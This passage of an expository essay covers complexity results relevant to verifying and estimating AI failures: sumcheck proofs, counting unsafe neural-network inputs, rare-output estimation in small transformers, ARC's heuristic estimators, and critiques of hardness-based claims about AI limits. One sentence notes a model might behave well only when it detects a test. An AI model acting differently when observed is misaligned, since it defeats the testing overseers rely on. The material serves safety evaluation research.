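3. The checker picks a random number, such as 4. The polynomial's value there is 6, so the prover must now show that g with x1 = 4 adds up to 6 over the other two variables.

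The later rounds treat x2 and x3 in the same way.

| Round | Prover sends | Values at 0 and 1 | Random point | Next total to prove |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 + x1 | 2 + 3 = 5 | 4 | 6 |
| 2 | 4 + x2 − 3x2² | 4 + 2 = 6 | 2 | −6 |
| 3 | −4 + 2x3 | −4 − 2 = −6 | 5 | 6 |

Finally, the checker computes g(4, 2, 5) without the prover's help. It gets (−2) × (−3) = 6, which matches, so it accepts the claim.

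If the prover had claimed 6 solutions, it would have to send a polynomial whose values at 0 and 1 add up to 6, such as 2 + 2x1. This agrees with the correct polynomial only at 0. At the random point 4 it gives 10 instead of 6, so the prover has to defend another false total in the next round. The last check fails unless the prover's false polynomial agrees with the correct one at one of the random points.

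Two different polynomials of degree d agree at no more than d points, so a false claim is very unlikely to pass if the checker chooses points at random from a large range. In practice, both parties do their arithmetic modulo a prime larger than 2^n. For a formula with 100 variables and 300 clauses, a false claim then passes the check with probability below 10^-25. This guarantee relies on no unproved assumption and holds however powerful the prover is.

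The protocol makes a count easy to check but no easier to find. To send 2 + x1, the prover must know that two solutions have x1 false and three have it true. Georgetown University's *Lecture 4* puts the prover's running time at 2^n steps or more and concludes that the protocol isn't practical. Even for the claim that a formula has no solutions, no known general protocol lets the prover avoid solving #P-complete problems.

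Both parties also need to know the formula. In its last step, the checker evaluates g at numbers other than 0 and 1. An auditor who can only run a model on ordinary inputs can't do this. To check a probability in a Bayesian network, the checker would need all the tables, and the check would show only that the sum was right, not that the tables described the world correctly.

An untrusted program for computing permanents can act as its own prover, because in the version for permanents the prover only answers questions about the permanents of other matrices. Lund and colleagues show that the checker can then conclude, with high confidence, either that the program's answer is correct or that the program makes a mistake on some matrix.

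Shamir extended the method to every problem in PSPACE. A planner with enough time could therefore convince a weak checker that no policy for a POMDP with a deadline earns more than a given reward.

### Counting a network's unsafe inputs

Safety claims about a trained neural network can also involve counting. Existing verification tools determine whether any permitted input makes a network break a rule, which is an NP-complete problem. *The #DNN-Verification Problem* (Marzari, Corsi and colleagues, 2023) studies the fraction of permitted inputs that cause a violation, called the violation rate, and proves that counting these inputs is #P-complete.

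A small network shows why. Let ReLU(z) be z if z is positive and 0 otherwise, and take a network with three inputs, each 0 or 1, whose output is

ReLU(1 − x1 − x2) + ReLU(1 − x2 − x3)

Each term is 1 if its clause in the running example fails and 0 if the clause holds. If the rule requires a positive output, the inputs that break it are the formula's five solutions, so the violation rate is 5/8. The same construction works for any formula, with one ReLU unit per clause, so no polynomial-time algorithm can compute the violation rate of every network with a single hidden layer unless P = PP. This is a worst-case result, so particular trained networks may be easier.

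Marzari and colleagues also give an exact algorithm that uses a standard verification tool to check whether a region of inputs contains any violations and whether it contains any safe inputs. If the region contains both, the algorithm cuts it in half and repeats the checks on each half. On a toy network with two inputs rounded to two decimal places, it found 8,951 violations among 10,201 inputs, or 87.7%. The number of regions grows too quickly for the algorithm to work on even moderately large networks.

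Their approximate method, CountingProVe, repeatedly splits the inputs so that each half should contain about half the violations, and keeps one half at random. Once the remaining region is small enough, it counts the violations there exactly and scales the result up. This gives a lower bound on the violation rate that holds with high probability. The bound can show that a network is unsafe, but showing that it is safe requires an upper bound. Applying the method to the safe inputs would provide one, but when violations are rare, a small percentage error in the count of safe inputs can exceed the total number of violations, as with formulas that have few solutions.

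The violation rate also treats all permitted inputs as equally likely. If the unsafe inputs are common in real use, a network with a tiny violation rate can still fail often.

### Explaining a single decision

Some explanations of a network's decision list the inputs most relevant to it. Under one precise definition, a set of inputs is a good explanation if the decision stays the same with probability at least δ when those inputs are fixed at their actual values and the rest are chosen at random.

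Suppose a classifier reports whether the running example is true, and all three inputs are true. Fixing only x1 keeps the answer "true" with probability 3/4, while fixing only x2 keeps it "true" with certainty. For δ = 0.9, the smallest explanation is therefore x2 alone.

Finding a small explanation requires searching over sets of inputs and counting for each set, as MAP and E-MAJSAT do. *The Computational Complexity of Understanding Network Decisions* (2019) proves that deciding whether an explanation of a given size exists is NP^PP-complete. Approximation doesn't help much in the worst case. According to *A Rate-Distortion Framework for Explaining Neural Network Decisions* (2019), if P ≠ NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee an explanation within a factor of d^(1−α) of the smallest, where d is the number of inputs and α is any fixed number between 0 and 1. With 10,000 inputs and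 α = 0.1, this factor is about 4,000.

Shapley values, another popular kind of explanation, give each input a share of the credit for the decision. All inputs start out random, and we then fix them at their actual values one at a time in a random order. An input's Shapley value is the average change in the probability of "true" when we fix that input. In the example, the values are 1/12 for x1, 5/24 for x2 and 1/12 for x3.

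Exact Shapley values can be used to count a formula's solutions. They always add up to the final probability minus the initial one, which here is 1 − 5/8 = 3/8, so subtracting their sum from 1 and multiplying by 2^n gives the number of solutions. Computing them exactly is therefore #P-hard for any type of model that can represent the formulas in Valiant's hardness result. Estimating them to within a fixed absolute error is easy, however, because each change in probability lies between −1 and 1 and we can average the changes over random orders.

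### What failure-free tests can prove

The simplest way to estimate how often a network fails is to test it on random inputs. If the failure rate is p, the probability of seeing no failures in N independent trials is (1 − p)^N. Setting this to 0.05 gives p ≈ 3/N, so a million trials without a failure show, at 95% confidence, only that the rate is below about 3 in a million. A service that answers a billion queries a day could still fail 3,000 times a day. To lower the bound to one in a billion, we would need about 3 billion trials without a failure.

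This limit comes from statistics and doesn't depend on P ≠ PP. It assumes that test inputs come from the same distribution as inputs in real use, so it no longer applies if users deliberately search for failures or if the model behaves well only when it detects a test.

Testers can search for failures too, and finding one proves that the model can fail. But an unsuccessful search gives no bound on the failure rate unless the testers know how likely their search was to succeed.

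### Estimating rare outputs of language models

A tester who can see a network's weights and internal activations might be able to estimate rates too low to measure by random testing. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) tested this on small transformers with one, two and four layers by estimating how often a random input would make a particular token the model's top prediction.

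They used eight input distributions, such as random Python tokens ending in a colon. For each model and distribution, they ran about 4.3 billion random inputs to measure how often the model output each token, then chose 256 tokens with rates between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion. Each estimation method could use only 65,536 model calls, so a given one of these tokens would usually not appear in plain sampling.

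Two of the methods used importance sampling, which draws inputs from a different distribution that makes the target token more common and then corrects for the change. If the token appears once in 100 million inputs under the original distribution and once in 100 under the new one, each appearance counts, on average, as a millionth of an appearance. One method used the model's gradients to choose better tokens for each position separately, and the other used a Markov chain that could also account for interactions between positions.

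The other two methods extrapolated from the model's activations. Quadratic Logit Decomposition, or QLD, splits each final activation vector into a part along one direction chosen for the target token and a remaining part. It assumes the two parts are independent, so the first part of any vector can be paired with the second part of any other, and 65,536 real vectors provide about 4.3 billion artificial combinations. The estimate is the fraction of combinations that would make the target token the top prediction, which can be computed by sorting the parts instead of testing every pair.

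Both importance sampling methods did better than QLD. The fourth method, which fitted a bell curve to the gap between the target token's score and the highest score, barely beat the best constant guess.

Importance sampling has to find inputs that produce the rare output, which can be impossible in practice. Wu and Hilton give the example of a model that outputs a cryptographic hash of its input. Nobody can feasibly find an input with a given 256-bit hash, but treating the output as random gives a sensible estimate of 2^-256 for that hash's probability. They therefore see more long-term promise in methods like QLD, even though these did worse in the tests.

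The experiments are far from measuring dangerous behaviour in a deployed system. The models were tiny, the input tokens were independent, and the target was always a single token. At a rate of one in a billion, even each "true" rate was an estimate based on about four appearances of the target token.

*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) also objects to how Wu and Hilton adjusted each method's estimates before scoring them. The adjustment prevented estimates of zero, which would have received an infinite penalty, but fitting it required the true rates, which a tester who needs an estimate doesn't have.

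Parulekar and Liu propose a penalty that stays finite at zero and a method, GA-AMLS, that estimates a rare event's probability in stages. A one-in-a-billion event is about as likely as 30 coin flips all landing heads, so the method can estimate 30 moderate probabilities instead of one tiny one. At each stage, it keeps the activation vectors closest to producing the target token, copies them and makes small random changes to the copies.

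Which method did best depended on how errors were scored. When overestimates and underestimates counted about equally, GA-AMLS beat QLD on the one-layer and four-layer models and nearly tied with it on the two-layer model. When underestimates counted much more, QLD could do better because it tended to overestimate. GA-AMLS relies on a fitted distribution of activations, so it can be wrong if real activations don't follow that distribution.

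### Heuristic estimators

QLD relies on the presumption of independence, the more general idea of treating two quantities as independent until there is a reason not to. In *Formalizing the presumption of independence*, Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022) propose building this kind of reasoning into a heuristic estimator, an algorithm that takes a mathematical quantity and a set of arguments about it and returns a best guess. Unlike a proof, such an argument can be undermined by a later one.

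In the running example, each clause is true with probability 3/4. If we presume that the clauses are independent, the formula is true with probability 9/16. Given an argument that the clauses share the variable x2, the estimator could add their covariance, 1/16, to reach the correct value of 10/16, or 5/8.

Such reasoning can be much faster than sampling. Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* gives the example of a catastrophe that requires three independent conditions, each with a probability of one in a million. A few million samples are enough to estimate the three probabilities roughly, and multiplying them gives 10^-18. Seeing the catastrophe itself would take about 10^18 samples. But if the three conditions shared a cause, the true probability could be one in a million, a trillion times higher than the estimate.

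The main open problem in the 2022 paper is to find an estimator that accepts valid arguments but not spurious ones. *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (2024) explores one requirement, that an estimator shouldn't be able to predict its own errors. For example, if it predicts that further arguments will raise its estimate on average, it should raise the estimate now.

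### The no-coincidence conjecture

Heuristic estimators can work well only if surprising facts about a network usually have an explanation that the estimator can use. Alignment Research Center's *A computational no-coincidence principle* turns this condition into a conjecture about reversible circuits, which map different inputs to different outputs.

A circuit with 3n input bits and 3n output bits has a surprising property if no input ending in n zeros produces an output ending in n zeros. With n = 10, about a million inputs end in ten zeros. If the outputs were random, about 1,024 of these inputs would produce outputs that also end in ten zeros, and the probability that none would is about 10^-445. A circuit that flips every bit has the property for an obvious reason, since it turns the final zeros into ones.

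The conjecture states that some polynomial-time algorithm can check explanations of this property. The algorithm must accept at least one polynomial-length explanation for every circuit with the property, and none for 99% of random circuits. If it had to reject every circuit without the property, the conjecture would be equivalent to NP = coNP, which most theorists think is false. The conjecture as stated is weaker because it allows the algorithm to accept some plausible but wrong explanations.

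Nobody has proved the conjecture, and its proposers suspect it can't be proved from the standard axioms of mathematics even if it is true. They also say it might be true for uninteresting reasons. An explanation could exist without anyone being able to find it, and a result about circuits might not carry over to trained networks.

In *Wide Neural Networks as a Baseline for the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture*, Dunbar and Aaronson (2025) propose a version of the conjecture for neural networks. They prove that very wide networks with random weights have nearly independent outputs exactly when the activation function is nonlinear and averages zero on normally distributed inputs. Tanh meets this condition, but ReLU doesn't unless we subtract a constant. Random networks of this kind could serve as a baseline for judging whether a trained network's behaviour is surprising.

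### Matching and beating random sampling

Since 2025, the Alignment Research Center has focused on a goal it calls the matching sampling principle. The principle is that every type of network has a "mechanistic" estimator that, given a suitable explanation of the network's structure, is at least as accurate as random sampling that takes the same time. A mechanistic estimator may run the network on some inputs, but its estimate may not rely on the assumption that the network behaves similarly on the others.

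An estimator that only matched sampling would not help with rare failures. Suppose a network fails once in a billion inputs. A million random trials usually produce no failures, so the estimate is zero. When a failure does appear, the estimate is about a thousand times too high. Always answering zero thus has a lower average squared error, which is the measure the principle uses. But the Alignment Research Center expects that an estimator able to match sampling on every network would far outperform it on highly structured networks, such as trained ones.

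So far, its positive results mostly concern random problems. In 2025 it reported mechanistic algorithms that compete with sampling at estimating the fraction of assignments that satisfy a random formula and the permanent of a random matrix. These results are consistent with the hardness of counting, because the algorithms give estimates and need to be accurate only on average.

*A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, a 2026 overview by a researcher at the Alignment Research Center, describes an algorithm that estimates the average output of a simple feedforward network with random weights more efficiently than sampling. The algorithm computes summary statistics of the inputs, such as means and correlations, and calculates how each layer changes them.

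The same researcher acknowledges that the group has no clear definition of "mechanistic" and doesn't fully understand any non-trivial case in which structure makes the standard estimate fail. Real inputs, such as people's questions to a chatbot, also don't follow a known formula, so the estimator would have to learn their distribution from examples.

Most cryptographers believe a program can be scrambled so thoroughly that no efficient observer can learn anything from its code beyond the program's output on each input. If someone scrambled a network's weights this way, studying them would reveal no more than running the network. To address this, the group proposes watching the network during training and recording each piece of structure as it forms, which requires access to the whole training process.

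## Arguments from hardness about the limits of AI

Several writers use hardness results to argue that AI systems can't be ideal reasoners, can't get far ahead of people, can't handle complex tasks or can't learn to behave like humans. Each argument needs an extra premise connecting a worst-case theorem to a real system, and most of the disagreement is about that premise.

### No real agent is an ideal reasoner

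An ideal Bayesian agent gives every event its exact probability, and an ideal expected-utility maximiser always takes the action with the highest average value. The argument against using such agents as models of AI goes as follows:

1. An ideal agent reasons and acts perfectly in every world, including every world that a factored model can describe.
2. In factored worlds, exact inference is PP-hard and finding the best plan is EXP-complete.
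3. A real agent can't carry out exponentially long computations.
4. Therefore no real agent is ideal in every factored world, and models of AI as an ideal optimiser describe no real system.

No polynomial-time agent can always choose correctly between acting in a factored world and taking a lottery that succeeds with probability θ. Correct choices would reveal whether any plan in that world succeeds with probability above θ (leaving ties aside), and no polynomial-time algorithm can always decide that. This result for planning needs no unproved assumption, whereas the corresponding result for inference depends on P ≠ PP.

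The best-known model of an ideal AI agent is AIXI, which Marcus Hutter proposed in 2000. AIXI considers every program that could be producing its observations and weights each program of L bits by 2^-L. It discards programs that contradict those observations, then takes the action with the highest expected reward under the rest. No algorithm can compute AIXI's choices, so AIXI could not be built even if P equaled PP. Hutter also described a computable version, AIXItl, which considers only programs of at most l bits that take at most t steps per decision. It needs about t × 2^l steps per decision. If l is 100, the length of about twelve characters of text, that is more than 10^30 × t steps.

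The conclusion is less sweeping if the agent doesn't have to be exact, or doesn't have to cope with every world.

| What the agent must do | Can a polynomial-time agent do it? |
|---|---|
| Give exact probabilities in every Bayesian network | No, if P ≠ PP |
| Estimate probabilities to within 0.01 without evidence | Yes, by forward sampling |
| Estimate probabilities to within 0.01 given any evidence | No, if NP ≠ RP |
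| Give exact probabilities in networks of low treewidth | Yes, by variable elimination |
| Find the best plan in every factored MDP | No |

Allowing small errors helps only when the agent has no evidence to condition on. Restricting the environments helps more, because an agent that meets only networks of low treewidth can do exact Bayesian inference in all of them. The argument therefore rules out an agent that is ideal in every environment, but not one that is ideal or nearly ideal in the environment it faces.

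Theorists also defend ideal models by arguing that an agent with inconsistent probabilities would lose money to anyone who noticed. In the running example, (x1 or x2) and (x2 or x3), an agent might price each of the 8 assignments at 1/8 but the formula at 9/16, because it treats the two clauses as independent. A bookmaker can then buy a ticket from the agent that pays $1 if the formula is true, for $9/16, and sell the agent $1 tickets on each of the five satisfying assignments, for $5/8 in total. The payouts cancel out, so the bookmaker is certain to gain $1/16.

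But if 5/8 of the assignments to a 100-variable formula satisfied it, the same bet would require about 8 × 10^29 tickets. The agent's prices would be inconsistent, yet no real bookmaker could exploit them this way. Pressure from competitors can therefore remove only inconsistencies that somebody can find. Logical induction allows for this by requiring only that no polynomial-time trader can make unlimited profits.

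An ideal model predicts a real agent best when the ideal choice is easy to work out. In the tiger problem, for example, any competent agent will listen before it opens a door, as the ideal model predicts. The model predicts poorly when the ideal choice depends on finding the most likely of 2^100 explanations. Bounded optimality avoids this difficulty by comparing only programs that the agent's machine can run.

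### Hard problems will limit superintelligence

Another argument is that hard problems will stop even a superintelligent system from achieving much more than people do. In *"Intelligence" is not a technical term. Hardness is*, the investor Keith Adams (2026) argues that hard problems limit every possible mind. *Many Common Problems are NP-Hard, and Why that Matters for AI*, a forum post, makes a milder version of the argument using everyday tasks such as packing a suitcase and seating guests at a wedding.

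The writer Ramez Naam applied similar reasoning to AI systems that design their successors. If designing a mind of intelligence N takes effort proportional to N², an AI with twice the ability of its designers could design a mind only √2 times as intelligent as they are, or about 70% as intelligent as the AI itself.

Gwern's essay *Complexity no Bar to AI* reconstructs the general argument in steps like these:

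1. Most tasks that matter to an intelligent agent are NP-hard or harder.
2. Agents can solve such tasks only when the instances are small.
3. The best agent can therefore solve only slightly larger instances than other agents can.
4. Solving slightly larger instances brings only slightly greater rewards.
5. Slightly greater rewards have only small long-term consequences.
6. Therefore AI systems that surpass humans will have only small long-term consequences.

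Gwern accepts that the conclusion follows from the premises but disputes the premises. The claim that agents can solve only small instances is based on the worst case rather than the usual one. The travelling salesman problem, finding the shortest route through a set of cities, is NP-hard, but programs have found the best route for as many as 85,900 cities. By 2007, they had also found a route through 1,904,711 cities that was at most 0.0474% longer than the shortest possible. An agent can often change the problem too. A warehouse robot doesn't need to see as well as a person if its owners put barcodes on the floor.

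These examples don't fully answer the argument for inference tasks. A route that is 0.05% too long is almost as good as the best one, but no efficient method can guarantee even a rough estimate of a conditional probability on every Bayesian network unless NP = RP. An agent that has to interpret rare evidence could therefore face a harder limit than one that plans deliveries. How often this happens depends on the structure of the agent's problems, which the worst-case theorem doesn't describe.

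The claim that the best agent can be only slightly ahead has a different weakness, which is that complexity classes ignore constant factors, such as the speed of the computer and the quality of the program. Two agents can face the same exponential growth and still differ greatly in what they can solve. Gwern makes this point with a fable about two worms. One argues that larger brains would be useless because solving mazes is exponentially hard. The other replies that this is a fact about mazes, and that some creatures could still solve them a hundred times faster than others.

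Small advantages can have large consequences. A delivery company that removes the last 1–2% of waste from its routes can gain a lot if its profit margin is only a few per cent. Advantages also add up over repeated contests. In 2016, the top chess program had a rating of 3358, while Magnus Carlsen's highest rating was 2882. The rating formula gives the program an expected score of 94% per game. If we treat this as its chance of winning each game, it would win about 99.8% of five-game matches.

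Naam's calculation leaves out easy ways for an AI to keep improving. An AI can make equally capable copies of itself, and it can use more copies or more hardware to achieve the next improvement. Even if progress slowed at each step, the system could still far exceed human ability. Gwern compares this with brains: humans have about 113 times as many neurons as cats, and although extra neurons seem to bring diminishing returns, the difference has had enormous effects on the world.

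Adams also proposes using hard problems as barriers around AI systems, as cryptography uses them to protect messages. His examples are NP-complete problems, but encryption needs problems that are hard for almost every randomly chosen key, and nobody has shown that P ≠ NP implies that such problems exist. An attacker may also be able to avoid the hard problem. Gwern notes that intelligence agencies have stolen keys, planted bugs in hardware and exploited faulty software without solving the mathematical problem behind the encryption.

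These replies show that complexity classes don't determine the size of any lead AI systems gain over humans, since both face the same theorems. They don't show that the lead will be large. One commenter on *Many Common Problems are NP-Hard* argued that a language model only needs to call a solver and that a good enough packing list will do. Replying to another commenter, who mentioned Gwern's essay, the post's author mostly agreed with Gwern and described complexity as "a soft limit in some circumstances". Gwern similarly concludes that the theorems show at most that neither humans nor AIs are omnipotent.

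### More hardware and quantum computers

Faster hardware alone does little to offset exponential growth in running time. If an algorithm takes 2^n steps for n variables, a thousandfold increase in computing power lets it handle about ten more variables in the same time, because 2^10 is 1,024. An agent that could handle 50 variables could then handle 60, and another thousandfold increase would take it to 70.

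Better algorithms can help much more than faster computers. In the number of steps that a 2^n algorithm needs for 50 variables, a 1.1^n algorithm could handle about 363. A thousandfold increase in computing power would then add another 72. If the exponential time hypothesis is true, researchers can reduce the base of the exponential for SAT only so far in the worst case. The hypothesis doesn't set such a limit for the particular instances an agent meets.

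Quantum computers are the most common suggestion for escaping the limit. BQP is the class of yes/no problems that a quantum computer can solve in polynomial time with an error probability of at most 1/3. Adleman, DeMarrais and Huang proved in 1997 that BQP is contained in PP. This holds because a quantum computer's output probabilities are sums of positive and negative contributions from exponentially many paths, and a PP computation can compare the positive total with the negative one.

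Nobody knows an efficient quantum algorithm for any PP-complete problem. If one existed, Toda's theorem would imply that quantum computers could efficiently solve every problem in the polynomial hierarchy. Most theorists doubt that they can, but nobody has proved it impossible.

Grover's algorithm lets a quantum computer search for a satisfying assignment in about 2^(n/2) steps, which at best doubles the number of variables it can handle. Deciding whether most assignments satisfy the formula can be even harder when the margin is thin. An algorithm that can only test assignments, without using the formula's structure, then needs a number of tests proportional to 2^n in the worst case, even on a quantum computer. Robert Beals and others proved this in 1998 without relying on any unproved assumption.

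Scott Aaronson proved in 2005 that quantum computers would be able to solve PP-complete problems if they also had postselection. This is the ability to keep only the runs in which a measurement has a chosen result, without paying for the other runs. The class of problems that such a machine could solve in polynomial time is called PostBQP, and Aaronson's theorem is

PostBQP = PP

Postselection is like rejection sampling in which the rejected draws add nothing to the running time. Real quantum computers can't do this, but they can reduce the number of repetitions needed to obtain a result of probability p from about 1/p to about 1/√p. For the patient with twenty symptoms, whose evidence has probability 2^-20, each matching sample would need about a thousand repetitions instead of a million. With 100 such symptoms, it would still need about 10^15.

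### Language-model agents can't do or check complex tasks

Sikka and Sikka (2025), in *Hallucination Stations*, apply a simpler kind of complexity argument to language models and the agents built from them:

1. A model that represents tokens as vectors of d numbers performs about N² × d operations on a prompt of N tokens, regardless of its content.
2. Some tasks require more operations than this.
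3. No computation can finish a task in fewer operations than the task requires.
4. Therefore a language model, or an agent that uses one, will unavoidably "hallucinate" on such tasks, and a similar agent can't reliably check the result.

In one measurement, a small Llama model performed 109,243,372,873 operations to process any prompt of 17 tokens. The argument that harder tasks exist relies on Hartmanis and Stearns's time hierarchy theorem of 1965, which states that, given enough extra time, algorithms can solve some problems that they can't solve with less. The theorem needs no unproved assumption.

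This argument is sound for a single pass through a model, but Sikka and Sikka state their theorem too broadly. They say a model must fail on any task that takes n³ steps or more, where n is less than the prompt length N. Since n is less than N, n³ can exceed N² × d only if n is larger than d. With d = 3,000, a task with n = 100 takes a million steps, while a single pass over the prompt takes more than 30 million.

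The paper's examples have similar problems. Multiplying two n × n matrices takes about n³ steps by the usual method. A prompt that lists both matrices contains at least 2n² tokens, so one pass already performs at least 4n⁴ × d operations, which is more than n³. Another example, listing every string of length k made from a given set of tokens, takes exponentially long for any computer or person because the answer is exponentially long. The paper claims that a model can't even calculate how many strings there are, but that takes only a short multiplication. With two tokens and k = 20, the answer is 2^20, or 1,048,576.

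The paper's definition of "hallucination" also differs from the usual one. It includes correct answers that a model reaches without properly carrying out the task, so even if the theorem were true, it wouldn't imply that the answers are always wrong.

The argument is weakest when the model can write a chain of thought before it answers, since polynomially many steps are enough for any problem in P. Sikka and Sikka reply that a single reasoning step may need more computation than one pass provides. However, a model can usually split such a step into smaller ones, just as ordinary computers do long calculations with simple instructions.

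Their other reply, that models have far fewer reasoning tokens than some tasks require, is more convincing. A model with a budget of 100,000 tokens can't write down all 2^50 assignments of a formula. They also cite work by Apple researchers on the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle that takes 2^n − 1 moves with n disks. With 20 disks, that is over a million moves. A model would run out of tokens long before listing them all, though a few lines of code can produce the whole list.

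Tools remove the N² × d limit because the solver or program, rather than the model, does most of the computation. This is why GPT-4 did so much better on Bayesian networks when it could write ProbLog programs. Sikka and Sikka's theorem therefore doesn't apply to agents that can run code, although such agents still face the limits of the programs they call. Sikka and Sikka agree that several models working together can do more than one, and mention composite systems as a possible remedy.

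Their claim about checking rests mainly on the travelling salesman problem. They say that to confirm a route through 20 cities is the shortest, an agent must compare about 10^17 routes unless it uses shortcuts such as heuristics or bounds computed in advance. But a standard dynamic programming method finds the shortest route in about 400 million steps, and an agent could call a program that uses it to check whether a given route is the shortest.

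Some claims are hard to check in the worst case. If NP ≠ coNP, some shortest routes have no short proof that they are the shortest. An agent that claims to have found the best possible schedule or plan may therefore be unable to give another agent convincing evidence. Other results are much easier to check than to find, such as a satisfying assignment, a formal proof or a route below a given length. An external checker can also verify some exact counts when the counter produces a suitable certificate. Whether agents can check one another's work therefore depends on what they claim and what evidence they provide, as well as on how hard the original task was.

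### Learning human-like behaviour is intractable

The most ambitious argument comes from van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024), in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*. They imagine an engineer who has examples of situations and how people behave in them, and who wants to learn a program that behaves similarly. Their argument has this form:

1. Building human-like AI by machine learning requires solving a problem they call AI-by-Learning.
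2. AI-by-Learning is intractable, even under ideal conditions.
3. Therefore no practical method can produce human-like AI from data, and any system that seems human-like in the near future is only a "decoy".

In AI-by-Learning, the engineer must find a program A of limited length that satisfies

Pr(A(s) is in B_s) ≥ |B_s| / |B| + ε(n)

Here s is a random situation described in n bits, B is the set of possible behaviours, and B_s is the set of behaviours that a person might show in situation s. The fraction |B_s| / |B| is the probability of choosing a suitable behaviour by chance. The program must beat this probability by ε(n), which can be as small as 1 divided by a fixed power of n. If there are 100 possible behaviours and five are suitable in each situation, the probability is 5%. With n = 1,000, a program that was right 5.1% of the time could be good enough.

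Van Rooij and colleagues make the engineer's task easier in other ways too. They assume that the data contain no errors, that the engineer can use any present or future learning method, and that a suitable program of the allowed length exists. The method can fail most of the time, as long as its probability of success isn't negligible. They argue that real engineers face a harder task, so the result gives a lower bound on the difficulty of building human-like AI.

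Their proof uses a problem called Perfect-vs-Chance. An algorithm receives random strings, each labeled 0 or 1. It is guaranteed that either some short, efficient program predicts every label, or no program of that length does noticeably better than guessing, and the algorithm must decide which is true. Shuichi Hirahara showed in 2022 that this problem is NP-hard.

If a fast method for AI-by-Learning existed, we could treat the strings as situations and the labels as behaviours, run the method several times, and test each resulting program on fresh examples. The labels would be predictable if one of the programs beat chance, and almost certainly unpredictable if none did. The method would therefore solve Perfect-vs-Chance, which is impossible in polynomial time if NP isn't contained in BPP.

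Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, objects that the proof requires a learning method to work on every distribution that a polynomial-time algorithm can sample from, whereas an engineer needs a method that works only on the kind of distribution that people produce. Human behaviour is highly structured. For example, a chess player's moves nearly always follow the rules, and photographs have regular patterns that random pixels lack. A method could learn such patterns and still fail on Perfect-vs-Chance.

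The same proof would apply if we replaced human behaviour with the labels of the photographs in the ImageNet dataset, which neural networks have learned to predict well. It would even apply to deciding whether an image's average brightness is above 128 on a scale from 0 to 255, which is trivial to compute. Guerzhoy compares the mistake to claiming that one particular formula is hard to satisfy because SAT is NP-complete.

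Suppose again that there are 100 possible behaviours and five are suitable in each situation. If nodding is suitable in 20% of situations, a program that always nods is right 20% of the time, well above the 5% expected by chance. For human behaviour, a trivial program can therefore meet the low standard for success that, according to the theorem, no method can reach. Always giving the same answer doesn't work in the hard cases of Perfect-vs-Chance, because the two labels must be almost equally common.

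The objection also undermines the claimed lower bound. Perfect data make the engineer's task easier, but having to learn any possible distribution makes it harder, and Van Rooij and colleagues don't prove that the task is easier overall.

One could try to repair the proof by arguing that people can carry out any algorithm, so their behaviour includes patterns that no method can learn. Guerzhoy replies that people have limited working memory and usually need to write down intermediate steps, which would make the algorithm easier to learn if the data included them. The data may also contain the algorithm's code. Some human behaviour is certainly unpredictable, such as a message encrypted with a secret random key, but human-like AI doesn't need to predict it, since no other person could either.

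Fully repairing the argument would require a precise definition of human-like behaviour and a proof that learning this behaviour is hard. The proof would also have to account for learning methods whose built-in assumptions suit human data, just as some neural networks are well suited to images. Guerzhoy doesn't claim to have proved that human-like AI is possible, and he agrees that nobody has proved it is inevitable.

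Guerzhoy (2026), in *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism in the Language of the Theory of Computation*, adds an argument from human origins. Physical processes on Earth produced people who can use language. If no physical process can do this efficiently unless P = NP, he argues, then either P = NP or humans exist through an exponentially unlikely accident. The argument is a reason to doubt that creating human-level language users is intractable for every physical process. It is weaker against the claim about learning from data, because evolution didn't copy examples of human behaviour. Evolution also had billions of years and a whole planet, and an asymptotic theorem doesn't determine whether that is enough for one particular case.

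### What benchmark scores show

Benchmark scores and game results can show that a forecast based on hardness was wrong without casting doubt on the theorem behind it. Nathan Myhrvold, formerly Microsoft's chief technology officer, suggested that people who work on computationally hard problems need never fear running out of work, because some mathematical problems will always be difficult for computers. Gwern replies that chess and Go are hard in the same way, yet programs already play both far better than any human. Go is PSPACE-hard on boards of unlimited size, but people play on a board of 19 × 19 points. The theorem describes how the required computation grows with board size, so it doesn't limit how well a program can play on that one board.

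Worst-case hardness theorems don't limit the scores that models can reach on mathematics benchmarks, and they give no reason to expect scores to stall. Finding formal proofs of limited length is NP-hard, but a benchmark contains a fixed number of problems, and a program that stored all the answers would score 100%. A high score also doesn't show that a model can solve NP-hard or PP-hard problems efficiently.

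Low scores are equally weak evidence that a hardness theorem explains a failure, as GPT-4's errors on small, easy Bayesian networks showed.

A more informative test would fix the amount of computation and measure how performance changes as problems from one family get larger. Testers could build problems with known answers, such as products of two large random primes, so they could include problems too large for existing solvers to finish. If a model could factorise much larger products than the best known algorithms can with the same computation, that would suggest it had found a better algorithm. If its performance collapsed at about the same size, that would be consistent with factorising being hard but wouldn't prove it.
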